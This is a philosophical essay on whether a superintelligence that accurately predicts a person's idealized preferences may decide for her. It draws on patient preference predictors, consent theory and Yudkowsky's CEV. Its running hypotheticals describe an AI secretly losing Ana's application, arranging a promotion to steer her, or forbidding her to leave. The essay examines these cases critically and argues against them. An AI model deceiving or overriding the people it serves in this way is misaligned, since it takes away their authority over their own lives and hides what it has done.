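A hospital might know with perfect accuracy that each of three patients would accept a transfusion if she were awake and fully informed. The first is unconscious and bleeding. The second is awake, but nobody has asked her. The third is competent, has heard the doctor's explanation, and refuses.

Accuracy matters most when the patient is unconscious. Nobody can ask her in time, and somebody else has to decide, since withholding the blood would also be a decision. Acting on a prediction of what she would choose doesn't override any decision she has made. Learning that she would have refused would matter too. Better knowledge can only help the doctors here, because their task is to find out what she would want.

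Asking for a patient's consent lets the patient decide, as well as telling the doctor what the patient wants. The second patient's doctor might start the transfusion without asking, and explain that the answer would have told him nothing new. This would be a good defense if the only purpose of asking were to find something out, and a hospital that could predict its patients' answers accurately enough could then stop asking them anything. Enoch mentions an example of Japa Pallikkathayil's, in which a colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you are certain that he would say yes, he hasn't said it, and he has a complaint if you take the book.

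Small matters can be exceptions. Most people would think it fine to touch a sleeping train passenger's shoulder to wake him at the last stop, and nobody could ask his permission first without waking him.

Like the second patient, Ana is awake and could be asked, but the superintelligence quietly loses her application without asking her. Her position is worse than the patient's. The doctor knows that the patient would say yes if he asked now. Ana would say no, which would get in the superintelligence's way, and she would say yes only after learning a great deal more.

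The third patient has already made a decision, which may conflict with the prediction. If she refused because of a mistake, such as thinking that the blood is the wrong type, the doctor should correct her. If she understands the facts and still refuses, a more accurate prediction of what she would say under other conditions does not weaken her refusal, because she wasn't trying to predict what she would say under those conditions. Enoch gives an example, which he credits to Peter Railton, of a composer who seems to have made a mistake in a score. If the composer is away, an editor who corrects it may be carrying out her decision. If she is beside him and insists that it is no mistake, he may still have reasons to change it, even loyalty to her music, but he can't claim to be following her decision.

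A refusal may not always be decisive. Enoch thinks it might be permissible to treat a conscious patient who refuses only from fear of needles, though he isn't sure. But he holds that if a person says no to sex, nothing she would have agreed to under other conditions can make up for that. He also points out that a fact can make a wrong less serious without making it permissible. Forbidding Ana to leave may therefore be a less serious wrong than forbidding a doctor who would never want to stay, however much they reflected. Accurate knowledge of Ana's idealized preferences helps to show whether she would want to stay on reflection, and so how serious the wrong is.

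### Predicting what patients want

Hospitals often treat people in the first patient's position. An advance directive sets out how a person wants doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. Most people never write one, and the directives that exist often fail to cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* In many countries a surrogate, usually a relative, then decides by substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided if she had been able to, and a moral claim that others should do what she would have decided.

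Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would choose. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. *I Wish I Knew* reports that surrogates who have discussed end-of-life care with the patient are less likely to say they don't know what she wants, but their predictions may be no more accurate.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, health and values, and ask which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient would most likely want from traits such as her age, religion and education. Critics objected that this would use facts about other people, which may have nothing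 to do with the patient's own values or reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing to further train a large language model on material from or about the individual patient, such as her emails, health records and interview answers.

When Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), nobody had yet tested their design, though they were working on a prototype. A related system built by other researchers, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%.

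The predictor's accuracy is 2.6 percentage points higher than the relatives', but the two figures come from different people answering different questions, so they show only that the predictor is about as accurate as a relative. It may still be useful to a patient who has no relatives, or to a daughter who is afraid of deciding alone.

Perfect accuracy is also hard to define. Researchers test predictors on people who can answer for themselves and so don't need one. An unconscious patient can't say whether a prediction was right, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A predictor could correctly identify what a patient wanted when she was last competent but not what she would say today.

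Starke and Jox argued that even an accurate predictor would fail to respect a patient's autonomy. They thought respect requires understanding the personal reasoning behind a preference, which comes from knowing someone's life. Earp and colleagues reply that a family who want to respect a grandfather's wishes benefit from knowing whether he would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model could point to reasons. It might find a 1990 email in which the patient, writing to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to live like that. The family could then judge how much the email should count.

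This reply seems right for a patient who can't speak. If the family's task is to find out what he would want, a machine's correct answer is better than a loving son's wrong one, even if the machine understands nothing. Earp and colleagues intend the prediction only as information for the people who have to decide. The critics would have a stronger case if someone treated it as the grandfather's own decision.

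*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient has left good evidence of her wishes, her family can consult it directly, and if she hasn't, a personalized predictor has nothing personal to learn from. This argument gives too little weight to the cases in between. For example, the evidence might be scattered through thirty years of letters, which no relative could read before the surgeon needs an answer.

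The critics Ballantyne and Style proposed using the predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive that the person can read, correct and approve while she is still competent. Once she signs it, the doctors can rely on what she has decided, and the model has only saved her some work. If she crosses out a line, the doctors should follow the correction, even if the model correctly predicted that a wiser version of her would have left the line in. The superintelligence could likewise draft a letter telling the conservatory that Ana isn't coming, and leave her to send it or tear it up.

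These proposals are for people who have lost the capacity to decide. Raising a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 100% would help them greatly, but it would be no reason to use the predictor on a competent patient who is refusing, since she has already given the answer it was meant to supply. The prediction also requires less extrapolation than in Ana's case, because the predictor only has to estimate what the patient would say if she could speak, not what she would come to value after learning everything relevant to her life.

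Accurate prediction doesn't settle whether to predict a person's choices or her deep commitments. Enoch describes a Christian Scientist who is as committed to her faith as anyone, but who would have given in and asked for blood if she had been awake and facing death. The doctors would treat her if they followed a perfect prediction of her choice, but not if they followed a perfect prediction of her deep commitments. Enoch says he isn't sure which they should follow.

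### Respecting choices and preferences

Grill, in *Respect for what?*, argues that people are wrong to look for a single thing to respect. On his view we owe respect to three things:

- a person's choices, as her behavior shows them;
- her actual preferences, meaning her overall comparisons of one option with another, weighted by how much she would give up to satisfy them;
- her "true preferences", which are the actual preferences left after removing those that cannot be satisfied, or cannot be satisfied together, while giving up as little as possible.

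True preferences deserve extra respect, but they do not cancel the claims of the others.

People's choices deserve respect even when nothing else is at stake. If a diner picks one of two identical hummus wraps, without caring which, it is disrespectful for someone else to swap it for the other. If a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake, a colleague has good reason to step in, but Grill thinks it would be slightly disrespectful to swap it without saying anything. A choice deserves more respect the more central it is to the chooser's life, so Ana's decision deserves far more respect than a choice of lunch.

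A person's preferences can count against their choice. Grill imagines a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge because he believes it is the only way to save his family, when in fact nothing he does can save them. He wants to save them more than he wants to stay alive, but that preference can't be satisfied, so it is not one of his true preferences. His preference for staying alive remains, and it gives others a reason to stop him from crossing.

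Suppose Ana's preference for composing has a strength of 8 and her preference for treating patients has a strength of 6, and she can't do both. Her actual preferences favor leaving by 2. Her true preferences also favor leaving, because giving up the weaker preference loses the least. This calculation leaves out the superintelligence's discovery that a fully informed Ana would stay, because Grill's filter only removes preferences. He rejects full information as a standard, arguing that a person could always learn more facts and might become someone very different by learning them.

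The result changes if Ana is mistaken about a fact. Suppose all 8 points come from wanting to study opera at a conservatory that no longer teaches it. The filter removes that preference and leaves the 6, so her true preferences favor staying, while her choice and her unfiltered preferences favor leaving. Grill has no formula for weighing her true preferences against her choice, and he thinks something of moral value is lost whichever one is overridden. But the superintelligence can avoid this loss by telling her about the opera department. If she then changes her mind, her choice and her preferences agree, and nobody has to override either.

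Grill's view still allows more interference than Ana might like. He thinks a bridge crosser's preferences can justify turning him back even after he has heard the warning. He also thinks one way to bring people's choices and preferences together is to arrange their circumstances so that they choose in line with preferences they already have. If Ana had a strong preference for medicine that she was failing to act on, his view might support the well-timed promotion. The reason would be a preference she has now, and it could still be too weak to outweigh her choice.

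Grill and Enoch also disagree about religious believers. Grill considers an unconscious Jehovah's Witness whose objection to blood rests partly on a wish to live forever in a future paradise on Earth. He thinks this wish can't be satisfied, and that without it her preference for recovery may prevail, which would give doctors some reason to transfuse even against her recorded choice. Enoch thinks others have reason to respect a believer's commitment even if her faith is entirely contrary to reason. A perfect model of the patient's mind wouldn't settle this, because the two philosophers could accept everything in it and still disagree about which part of her to respect.

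### From one person to everyone

CEV widens the gap between what people would choose and what they have chosen, because other people's extrapolated volitions can override a person's own. Suppose this time that a fully informed Ana would leave medicine, but that most of humankind, if they knew more and thought better, would want trained doctors to keep working during a shortage. If that wish were strong and settled enough, CEV could keep her in her job. The superintelligence would know that both her actual self and her informed self object, and this knowledge would weaken its claim to be carrying out her will.

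Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would leave such matters alone, and strong opposition from a minority would count against the majority's wish. But he called a much worse result "a real possibility", in which 80% of humanity agreed with one another and voted to disenfranchise the 20% who disagreed with them. He also suggested that 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something might be enough to design the system's successor. Such a system could act for everyone while knowing that about a fifth of them would object.

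This was part of what troubled Christian Rovner, the correspondent who worried about coercion. He was uncomfortable with letting a majority decide matters that many people regard as inalienable rights. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can learn about such a right only from the people who believe in it, so the right may be overruled if most extrapolated people do not share that belief. He asked whether Rovner would want a minority's idea of a right to have power over him. Rovner said he wanted it to have power only over the people who held it. Yudkowsky thought building that into the system would mean choosing libertarianism for all humankind. He refused to write in even a short list of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong, but he guessed that humanity's own volition would add a bill of rights later.

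The two choices do not impose equally on people, even though somebody has to choose a starting point. A rule that lets others keep Ana in medicine takes away her choice of career, while a rule against it limits what they may do to her and leaves them free to choose their own careers. Yudkowsky's better argument is that a system that acted separately on each individual's extrapolated volition might find no wish in a baby's mind to grow into an ordinary adult, and few parents would accept the result. This is a good reason to let adults' wishes count in raising children, but it doesn't show why a majority should decide for a competent adult.

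Defenders could also point out that democracies bind people who voted against a law. But those people voted and can campaign to repeal it, whereas the system only worked out how Ana would vote and counted that on the losing side. Defenders might answer that on reflection she would accept the procedure despite losing under it. That answer still relies on hypothetical consent, and some people would not give even that. Yudkowsky allowed that 5% of humanity, perhaps including himself, might turn out to be pure libertarians on reflection. A perfect model of such a person could show that they had not agreed to CEV and never would.

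## Respect for people as the ones who direct their own lives

The fact that Ana has not agreed to stay matters only if the decision was hers to make. When a parent sends a five-year-old to bed, nobody asks whether the child consented, because bedtime is for the parent to decide. On the respect ground, the choice between medicine and music belongs to Ana, even if someone else would choose better. Berlin asserted something like this when he called paternalism an insult. Later philosophers who tried to explain it disagree about whether running one's own life is a large part of living well or a right that people have regardless of the good or harm that results. This matters because a ruler who is never wrong could correctly weigh the good of running one's own life, but if Ana has a right to decide, there may be nothing for him to weigh.

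### Mill on a person's own mode of life

Besides his argument about who knows best, Mill gave another in the third chapter of *On Liberty*. If a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, he wrote, his own way of laying out his life is the best, not because it is best in itself but "because it is his own mode". He gave three reasons why people should not simply follow the customs of others:

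- the others' experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it;
- they may have read it correctly, but their way of life may not suit this person;
- even if a custom is good and suits him, following it merely because it is the custom gives him no practice in judging and choosing.

Accuracy removes the first two reasons, because the superintelligence has drawn on wide experience and has studied Ana in particular. Mill wrote that a man cannot get a coat or boots to fit him unless someone makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that it is no easier to fit him with a life. A superintelligence with a complete model of Ana can answer this too, because it knows what kind of life would fit her.

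The argument about practice is harder to answer. Mill thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs no faculty except an ape's ability to imitate. He admitted that such a person might be "guided in some good path" and kept out of harm's way, but asked what his worth as a human being would be. Mill thought that what kind of people we are matters as well as what we do. He imagined machines in human form that could grow corn, build houses and churches, fight battles, try legal cases, and even say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange the men and women of his day for them, even though he considered those people starved specimens of what human nature could produce.

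It is less clear how far this protects Ana. Mill called individuality "one of the leading essentials of well-being", which makes it a good that a ruler can weigh against other goods. The superintelligence might agree that Ana needs practice in choosing and leave her many other decisions to practice on. If it arranged a promotion for her, she would still have to think hard about whether to accept. In terms of the earlier inequality, Mill has given reasons to make v large, but has not shown that the inequality is the wrong way to settle who decides.

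Yet Mill also stated a rule that seems to forbid such weighing. In the book's opening chapter, part of which appears online as *Individual Freedom*, he wrote that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him, and that this principle should govern absolutely. An absolute ban would rule out paternalism however much good it did.

This is a strange rule for a utilitarian. One explanation is that a rule without exceptions works better than letting fallible people decide when to make them. That would defend the rule against human rulers, but the superintelligence would know which exceptions to make. Darwall (2006) offers another explanation in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, reading Mill as holding that autonomy is part of a person's happiness as well as a means to it. On this reading autonomy counts for more, but it is still one benefit among others. If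 Mill meant the rule to be absolute even for a ruler who never errs, he needed to argue that people have a right to autonomy, as well as that it is good for them.

Mill's argument would allow a superintelligence that honestly advised people. He wrote that an exceptional person can claim only "freedom to point out the way", because the power to compel others would stunt their development and corrupt the person who held it. We have assumed that power does not corrupt this superintelligence, but its power over Ana could still stunt her development.

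### A claim to decide

Darwall thinks that treating autonomy as a benefit misses what is wrong with paternalism. He imagines a middle-aged woman staying with her parents, who urge her, over her protests, to eat her broccoli. They have considered how much making her own decisions matters to her and concluded that she would still be better off eating it. Darwall expects that they would be mistaken, but he thinks they would be failing to respect her even if they were right, because she has the authority to demand, within certain limits, that others let her make her own choices. When she was small, they could properly be guided by her welfare alone. She gained this authority by growing up, whether or not she became a better judge than her parents of what is good for her.

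Claims also rule out some trade-offs that benefits allow. Suppose that interfering with one person's choice would shock somebody else into not interfering with a third person in exactly the same way. If autonomy is only a good to promote, you have no reason to hold back, since one interference will happen whatever you do. But if the first person has a claim against you, you do have a reason to hold back, because you would be the one violating it. Likewise, the superintelligence could not justify losing Ana's application by showing that this would save another doctor's.

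*Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), a survey of work on autonomy, lists four related meanings that Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, gave the term: the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character based on that condition, and the "sovereign authority" to govern oneself. A superintelligence might improve Ana's capacity for self-government, and even her character, by teaching her. But it cannot exercise her sovereign authority for her just by knowing her well.

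As Darwall notes, "autonomy" originally meant the right of states to run their own affairs. Suppose a neighboring power annexed a country and then passed exactly the laws that the country's parliament would have passed after long reflection. The citizens might have better laws, but they would no longer be independent. Feinberg held that a person is sovereign over her own life in this strict sense, so even a small intrusion violates her sovereignty. On his view, a ruler who is never wrong about Ana has no more right to decide about her career than one who is often wrong.

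Feinberg did let others step in when a choice is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own, for example when someone doesn't know that the bridge ahead is damaged. But ignorance justifies stopping someone only until she has heard the relevant facts. This limit still applies if defenders of the superintelligence argue that everyone is ignorant about nearly everything compared with it, so perhaps no human choice is voluntary enough. The superintelligence can tell Ana the relevant facts at any time.

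Seana Shiffrin's account, from 2000, is even less favorable to the reply from accuracy. She denies that a paternalist has to be concerned with the other person's welfare. In a passage quoted in Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), she says it may be enough that he acts because he "knows better than the agent, or may better implement" something that the agent has authority to do herself. The machine's defenders cite its superior knowledge to excuse taking over Ana's decision, but on Shiffrin's account acting on that knowledge is what makes the takeover paternalistic. It therefore matters what Ana has authority over. She has authority over whether she resigns and where she applies, but not over whether the conservatory admits her or the hospital offers her a promotion.

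### Two ways of doing what a patient wants

Respect may be easiest to separate from accuracy in a case where nothing goes wrong. In an example of Groll's, Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits, but he refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl needs the same tube and also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't understand the risks and benefits, and believes in a conspiracy involving his doctor. He has never been competent, so there are no earlier instructions to follow. Suppose that each man goes without the tube because he doesn't want it.

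Carl's and Bob's refusals play different parts in the two decisions. The person who decides for Carl has to ask what is best for him, and his resistance is relevant because forcing surgery on him might do more harm than good. Having some control over his life may also be good for him in itself. If these considerations outweigh everything else, Groll calls Carl's will "substantially decisive". Bob's will is "structurally decisive". His refusal works like an order, so his doctor should leave the benefits of the tube out of her deliberation rather than weigh his refusal against them.

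Bob's doctor could therefore wrong him even if she does what he wants because he wants it. Groll imagines her considering everything that bears on Bob's welfare, including his wishes, and announcing that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob could reasonably reply that it was not her decision. The superintelligence might treat Ana in the same way. If it let her leave because it calculated that she would resent staying so bitterly that leaving was better, it would be treating her as if she were like Carl.

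People who side with the daughter in the broccoli example may be applying a rule they learned from dealing with fallible parents. Bob's example avoids this difficulty, because his doctor makes no mistake about his welfare. Bob still has a complaint, which is good evidence that error is not the only thing wrong with paternalism. It is weaker evidence that the remaining wrong is serious, since Bob has suffered only an affront.

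Groll also explains why greater knowledge doesn't defeat a decision the way it defeats a belief. The more evidence there is against what an expert tells you, the less reason you have to believe it. But if someone is entitled to make a demand of you, evidence that complying will do no good doesn't take away your reason to comply. So the superintelligence may be able to refute Ana's belief that she would be happier as a composer, but that wouldn't defeat her decision to resign.

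The same distinction bears on how to design a machine that defers to people. *Humanity Compatible* (Wright 2023) discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to seek guidance before acting, and the more uncertain it is, the stronger the reason. Russell expects the uncertainty to be permanent. But uncertainty gives a machine reason to ask only in order to learn something, so a machine with accurate knowledge of Ana would have little reason of this kind to ask her anything.

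Wright would have the machine respect a person's will for a different reason. Suppose someone knows that she needs a medical treatment but declines it because she is afraid of the pain. A machine that aims to satisfy preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. Wright's preferred machine would first respect her refusal and then help her with her fear. It would do so even if it could predict every answer she gave.

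### When a low opinion is correct

Jonathan Quong (2011) argues that paternalism involves a negative judgment about someone's abilities. Cholbi (2016) reports in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that these abilities include practical reasoning, willpower and managing emotions. On such views, paternalists wrong people by denying them the standing of equals who can run their own lives. But if Ana would choose badly, it is not obvious how the superintelligence wrongs her by thinking so.

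Groll's account faces the same difficulty. He describes two company owners, Eleanor and Zella, who ban trans fats from their staff cafeterias. Eleanor does it purely for her employees' health, although they have all told her they oppose the ban. Zella does it because her employees asked her to and persuaded her that it would be good for them. The employees have no obvious right to a particular menu, and Eleanor could have imposed the same ban to save money without being paternalistic. Groll thinks Eleanor acts wrongly because part of her reason, unlike Zella's, is that her employees are likely to judge badly.

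This helps to explain what is wrong with the well-timed promotion. Ana has nothing to complain about if the hospital promotes her because it needs someone to run a department, but she does if the superintelligence arranges the same promotion because it doesn't trust her to choose well. Groll admits, though, that he has not explained why paternalism is wrong when the low opinion behind it is justified. He calls this a hard question and says that answering it would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy.

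Part of the difficulty disappears if Ana lacks information rather than judgment. The superintelligence can then give her the information, which implies nothing bad about her. It shows a low opinion of her only if it decides that telling her would not be enough.

Cholbi tries to answer the harder part by arguing that any power to make decisions can go wrong, so respecting such a power means respecting something fallible. This is persuasive, because if Ana had authority over her career only when she was about to decide correctly, the real authority would belong to whoever judged whether she was correct. Cholbi adds Ian Carter's idea that we respect people as moral agents by disregarding what we notice about their differing abilities when we decide how to treat them. This applies to everyone with the minimum abilities of a moral agent.

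Cholbi compares this with a judge who has to set aside hearsay or coerced evidence. Coerced evidence is the better comparison. Courts distrust hearsay largely because it is unreliable, and a perfectly reliable witness would remove that worry, but a judge should ignore what a suspect said under torture even if it is true. Similarly, the superintelligence can't avoid knowing what Ana would choose on reflection, but it can refuse to use that knowledge to decide for her.

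A defender might object that next to a superintelligence, everyone falls below the minimum for competence. We don't let small children run their own lives, and the gap between Ana and the machine may be wider than the gap between a child and her parents. But Bob is competent to decide about his operation because he can understand what his doctor tells him and make up his mind, even though he knows far less medicine than she does. If the standard rose with the abilities of the most capable person involved, better doctors would make their patients incompetent, and a brilliant mother could keep treating her grown daughter as a child.

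The objection is stronger when no explanation could make the reasons for staying intelligible to Ana, a case Yudkowsky called long distance. She may then be unable to judge those reasons at all. But she can still understand that a far wiser adviser is warning her against leaving and decide how much to trust it, as patients often do with surgeons whose reasoning they cannot follow.

### Fitting a life and having the final say

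Enoch's two reasons for caring about consent correspond to two values in autonomy. Non-alienation is having a life that fits one's deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say over that life. Accurate knowledge, like hypothetical consent, can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. Whether Ana's life fits her commitments depends on what the life and the commitments are like, so someone who knows enough about both can make the life fit the commitments without her taking part. But sovereignty depends on who decides, so if the superintelligence decides, Ana lacks it, however well it has predicted her.

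Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, assumes that a life is better, other things being equal, when the values and choices of the person living it do a good deal to shape it. Her values and her choices can pull apart. Suppose that medicine fits Ana's present commitments, and is not merely what she would want after learning a great deal more. There are then four possible outcomes:

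| What happens | Does her career fit her deep commitments? | Does she have the final say? |
|---|---|---|
| The superintelligence tells her, and she stays | Yes | Yes |
| The superintelligence tells her, and she leaves | No | Yes |
| It quietly arranges for her to stay | Yes | No, though she may think so |
| It forbids her to leave | Yes | No |

Someone who cared only about non-alienation would prefer the secret arrangement to honest advice that Ana rejects. Anyone who defends letting her go has to give some weight to sovereignty and admit that she may lose a life that would have suited her. Accurate knowledge of her preferences makes us more certain of what she would lose if we respect her choice, but it doesn't give her a say in the secret arrangement.

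Even non-alienation may require more than a life that fits whatever commitments someone has. Enoch argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice played a certain kind of role in causing it. Suppose a music school turned Ana away at twelve because she was a girl, and she taught herself to prefer biology. An accurate model of her mind would include her devotion to medicine, but it would omit a reason to doubt that devotion unless it also covered how she came to have it.

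### The argument applied to Ana

We can now state the respect ground as an argument:

1. A competent adult has the authority to settle matters that chiefly concern her own life.
2. She keeps this authority even when she is about to settle them badly.
3. Anyone who settles such a matter for her because he judges it better takes a decision that belongs to her.
4. Taking such a decision wrongs her, unless something weighty enough justifies it.
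5. So a superintelligence that settles Ana's career for her wrongs her, however accurate it is, unless something weighty enough justifies it.

The superintelligence's accuracy does not contradict any of the premises. A defender of the superintelligence has to reject premise 2 or argue that Ana's good is weighty enough under premise 4. Bob's case supports premise 2, and so does the point that a power to make only correct decisions would be hardly any power.

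If the superintelligence tells Ana what it knows, it has not settled anything for her, so premise 3 does not apply. But according to Cholbi, George Tsai argues that someone can offer a person good reasons in a paternalistic way, for example by giving her too many to consider while pressing her to decide quickly. The superintelligence could do this by reciting ten thousand facts about Ana's patients on the night before the conservatory's deadline. To respect her, it would also have to give her time to consider what it said and let her stop listening. Withholding information for someone's own good can be paternalistic too, so keeping quiet would not automatically be more respectful.

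To compare ways of taking the decision from her, we can use Cholbi's division of practical reasoning into three powers:

- *recognition*, the power to see an option as worth considering;
- *discrimination*, the power to weigh options and choose between them;
- *satisfaction*, the power to carry out what one has chosen.

The superintelligence would interfere with Ana's recognition if it kept her from learning that people study composition. It would interfere with her discrimination if it exaggerated how poor most composers are, and with her satisfaction if it lost her application. Cholbi thinks interference with recognition is the most serious, because it limits what she can weigh and therefore what she can do. Interference with satisfaction is the least serious, because it leaves her free to form her own aims.

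By this ranking, the promotion may be more paternalistic than the lost application, even though it looks much kinder. The lost application affects only Ana's least central power. The promotion gives her a reason to stay that has nothing to do with the merits of medicine or music, so it arguably affects how she weighs them. But Cholbi ranks acts only as paternalism, and he allows that other wrongs, such as deception, can change the overall verdict. Losing the application deceives both Ana and the conservatory, so it may well be worse overall.

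Premise 3 applies both to the secret arrangement and to forbidding Ana to leave. Forbidding her also stops her from carrying out her choice, but she knows about it and can object, ask for the reasons, and try to get the decision reversed. The secret arrangement takes the decision from her and also keeps her from learning that there is anything to object to.

### People who choose badly

Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), argues that philosophers overvalue people's freedom to make decisions that defeat their own aims. Smokers usually want long and healthy lives, and Conly would ban cigarettes to help them get what they want. A superintelligence would strengthen her argument. Human legislators may choose the wrong means to people's aims and must make one law for everyone, while a superintelligence could identify which individuals were defeating their own aims.

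The best answer concedes that the driver on her way to the tobacco shop does not dispute that she should keep her appointment, so telling her more about it may not help, and interfering would at least serve an aim she already has. Cholbi ranks this among the less serious kinds of interference. But Conly's argument is about means, and Ana disagrees with the superintelligence about what to aim at. The argument would apply to Ana if she had merely picked the wrong conservatory, but then telling her so would be enough.

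Arneson has gone further and defended hard paternalism, interfering with people for their own good even when their choices are informed and voluntary. He has also argued that a strict ban on paternalism is unfair because it benefits people who choose well and harms those who choose badly, who are often badly off already. This objection is serious because people with good judgment may find it easy to praise a right that will never do them much harm.

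But the unfairness depends partly on what help people get. People who choose badly now often get poor advice too. If everyone could consult an honest superintelligence, the gap between good and bad choosers would probably shrink, and nobody would have to lose the final say. Some people would still understand excellent advice and make choices that harm them. The ban on paternalism would be worse for them than for others, and someone who believes in a right to decide has to accept this consequence.

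Another objection is that a right to ruin one's own life isn't worth having. In *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, Barilan (2011) argues that forcibly preventing competent people's irrational and self-harming acts offends their dignity. We can accept this without valuing the ruin, just as we can think officials should count a foolish vote without valuing the vote. Ana's right to choose her career covers bad choices because otherwise she would only have permission to do what somebody else had approved.

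That reply works for ordinary mistakes, but it is weaker when someone is about to lose nearly everything. Feinberg's strict sovereignty would forbid even a brief interference that saved a competent, well-informed person from a disaster she had chosen. Cholbi thinks an act's paternalism counts strongly against it, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh this objection. How large the benefit must be depends on which power the act interferes with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefit of 100 would justify blocking what Ana has chosen to do, 200 would justify distorting how she weighs her options, and 400 would justify hiding an option from her. If staying were worth 150 to her, the superintelligence could block her, setting aside any other wrongs that might involve, but could not lie to her about composers' incomes. Cholbi also thinks a conscientious paternalist should interfere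 with the least central power that is enough to achieve the goal.

Accuracy helps here because a fallible ruler who thinks the benefit is 150 may be badly wrong, and the superintelligence would not be. It could recognize the rare cases in which respect should give way, and it would be less likely to mistake other cases for them. But Ana's case doesn't appear to be one of these exceptions. We know that she would prefer to stay in medicine if she were fully informed, but not by how much. She might prefer it only slightly, and few doctors who take up composing ruin their lives. To justify overriding her, the superintelligence would have to show that leaving would be a disaster and that warning her had failed or could not work.

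### Whether a machine can insult anyone

Berlin thought that only members of a person's own society could give her the recognition she wants. This leaves open whether a machine can insult her by withholding it. The answer depends partly on whether the insult explains why paternalism is wrong or results from that wrong. Cholbi holds that paternalism is insulting because it intrudes on someone's agency. He contrasts this with Nicolas Cornell's view, on which the insulting message explains the wrong. If Cornell is right, and a machine expresses nothing when it overrides Ana, it may not wrong her in this way. If Cholbi is right, the intrusion is wrong whether or not it carries a message.

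Cholbi also argues that paternalism is wrong because of the mistrust an act shows, which may differ from what the person acting feels. He compares paternalism to cruelty, which can be unintentional. The superintelligence's treatment of Ana could therefore show mistrust even if it did not feel superior to her.

Darwall's account raises a harder problem, because he argues that anyone who makes a claim on another assumes that both of them can accept and act on reasons that come from their authority as free and rational agents. Wright denies that machines have this kind of freedom. On this view, they can be programmed to do what is right but cannot freely choose to do it because it is right. Ana might then be in no better position to demand respect from the superintelligence than from a locked door. But unlike a door, a superintelligence that could understand she was claiming the decision as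 hers, and would step aside for that reason, could do most of what her demand asks, whether or not it is free.

If the machine cannot answer for what it does, Ana can still hold the people who installed it responsible. They decided that a machine should settle her career whenever it knew better than she did. That decision insults her because it treats her as someone who may not run her own life, even if the people who made it had never heard of her.

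The installers might reply that they live under the same machine, so they don't regard Ana as inferior. This answers part of the complaint. Cholbi fears that when people don't trust one another's judgment, some of them end up marginalized or ranked below the rest, and a machine that overruled everyone equally need not rank anyone below anyone else. But Ana also objects to losing the decision, and she has still lost it even if everyone else has lost theirs. The installers could give up authority only over their own careers, because they had none over hers.

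## The reply that idealized preferences include the wish to choose for oneself

A defender of the superintelligence can accept much of the respect ground but deny that it counts against the machine. Suppose Ana cares about running her own life. A superintelligence with a complete model of her mind knows this. If she would still care about it after learning everything relevant, then deciding for herself is among her idealized preferences, and a machine that acts on those preferences will let her decide. On this view, critics who fear a machine that ignores people's wish for independence are imagining one that is wrong about what people want.

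The reply can take the form of an argument:

1. Many people want to make the important decisions in their own lives, even if someone else would decide better.
2. Many of them would still want this after full information and careful reflection.
3. A superintelligence that acts accurately on their idealized preferences would therefore leave those decisions to them.
4. So it would treat them much as the respect ground says it should.

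For this reply, we also need to know what a fully informed Ana would want the superintelligence to do if the actual Ana decided to leave medicine. So far we have supposed only that the informed Ana would stay. She might think that leaving is a mistake and still want the decision to be Ana's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the informed Ana values staying by choice at 100 and leaving by choice at 70. If she values being kept in medicine at 60, the superintelligence should let Ana leave. If she values it at 80, the superintelligence should keep her there. In the earlier model, v was the value to Ana of choosing for herself, and under this reply her idealized self sets v.

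### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky expects CEV to extrapolate self-reliance and liberty, along with love, laughter and naughtiness. He contrasts CEV with plans to give an AI a short list of moral principles. He argues that human psychology has hundreds of drives, so a list of ten would leave most of them out. A machine that followed the list might keep everyone from harm but take away their liberty, because nobody had listed it. He mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their freedom. CEV is supposed to avoid this by starting from whole human minds.

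Yudkowsky also guesses that people's extrapolated volition would settle on a small set of background rules and "not optimize every detail of individual lives". These rules would work like laws of nature. One such rule today is that people grow old and die, which he would like to change. The rules should be few enough for people to learn in a reasonable time, and clear enough for them to predict and shape their world. He expects CEV to give civilization emergency first aid, not to decide its future. In such a world Ana might never grow old, and no machine would interfere with her application to the conservatory.

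But Yudkowsky leaves these features out of the system's starting design because, he says, they are guesses about what people would want, and a wrong guess would be hard to remove once built in. The system would therefore stay out of people's careers only if humankind's extrapolated volition favored that. If people would on reflection prefer closer management, the system would manage them more closely, including those who object now.

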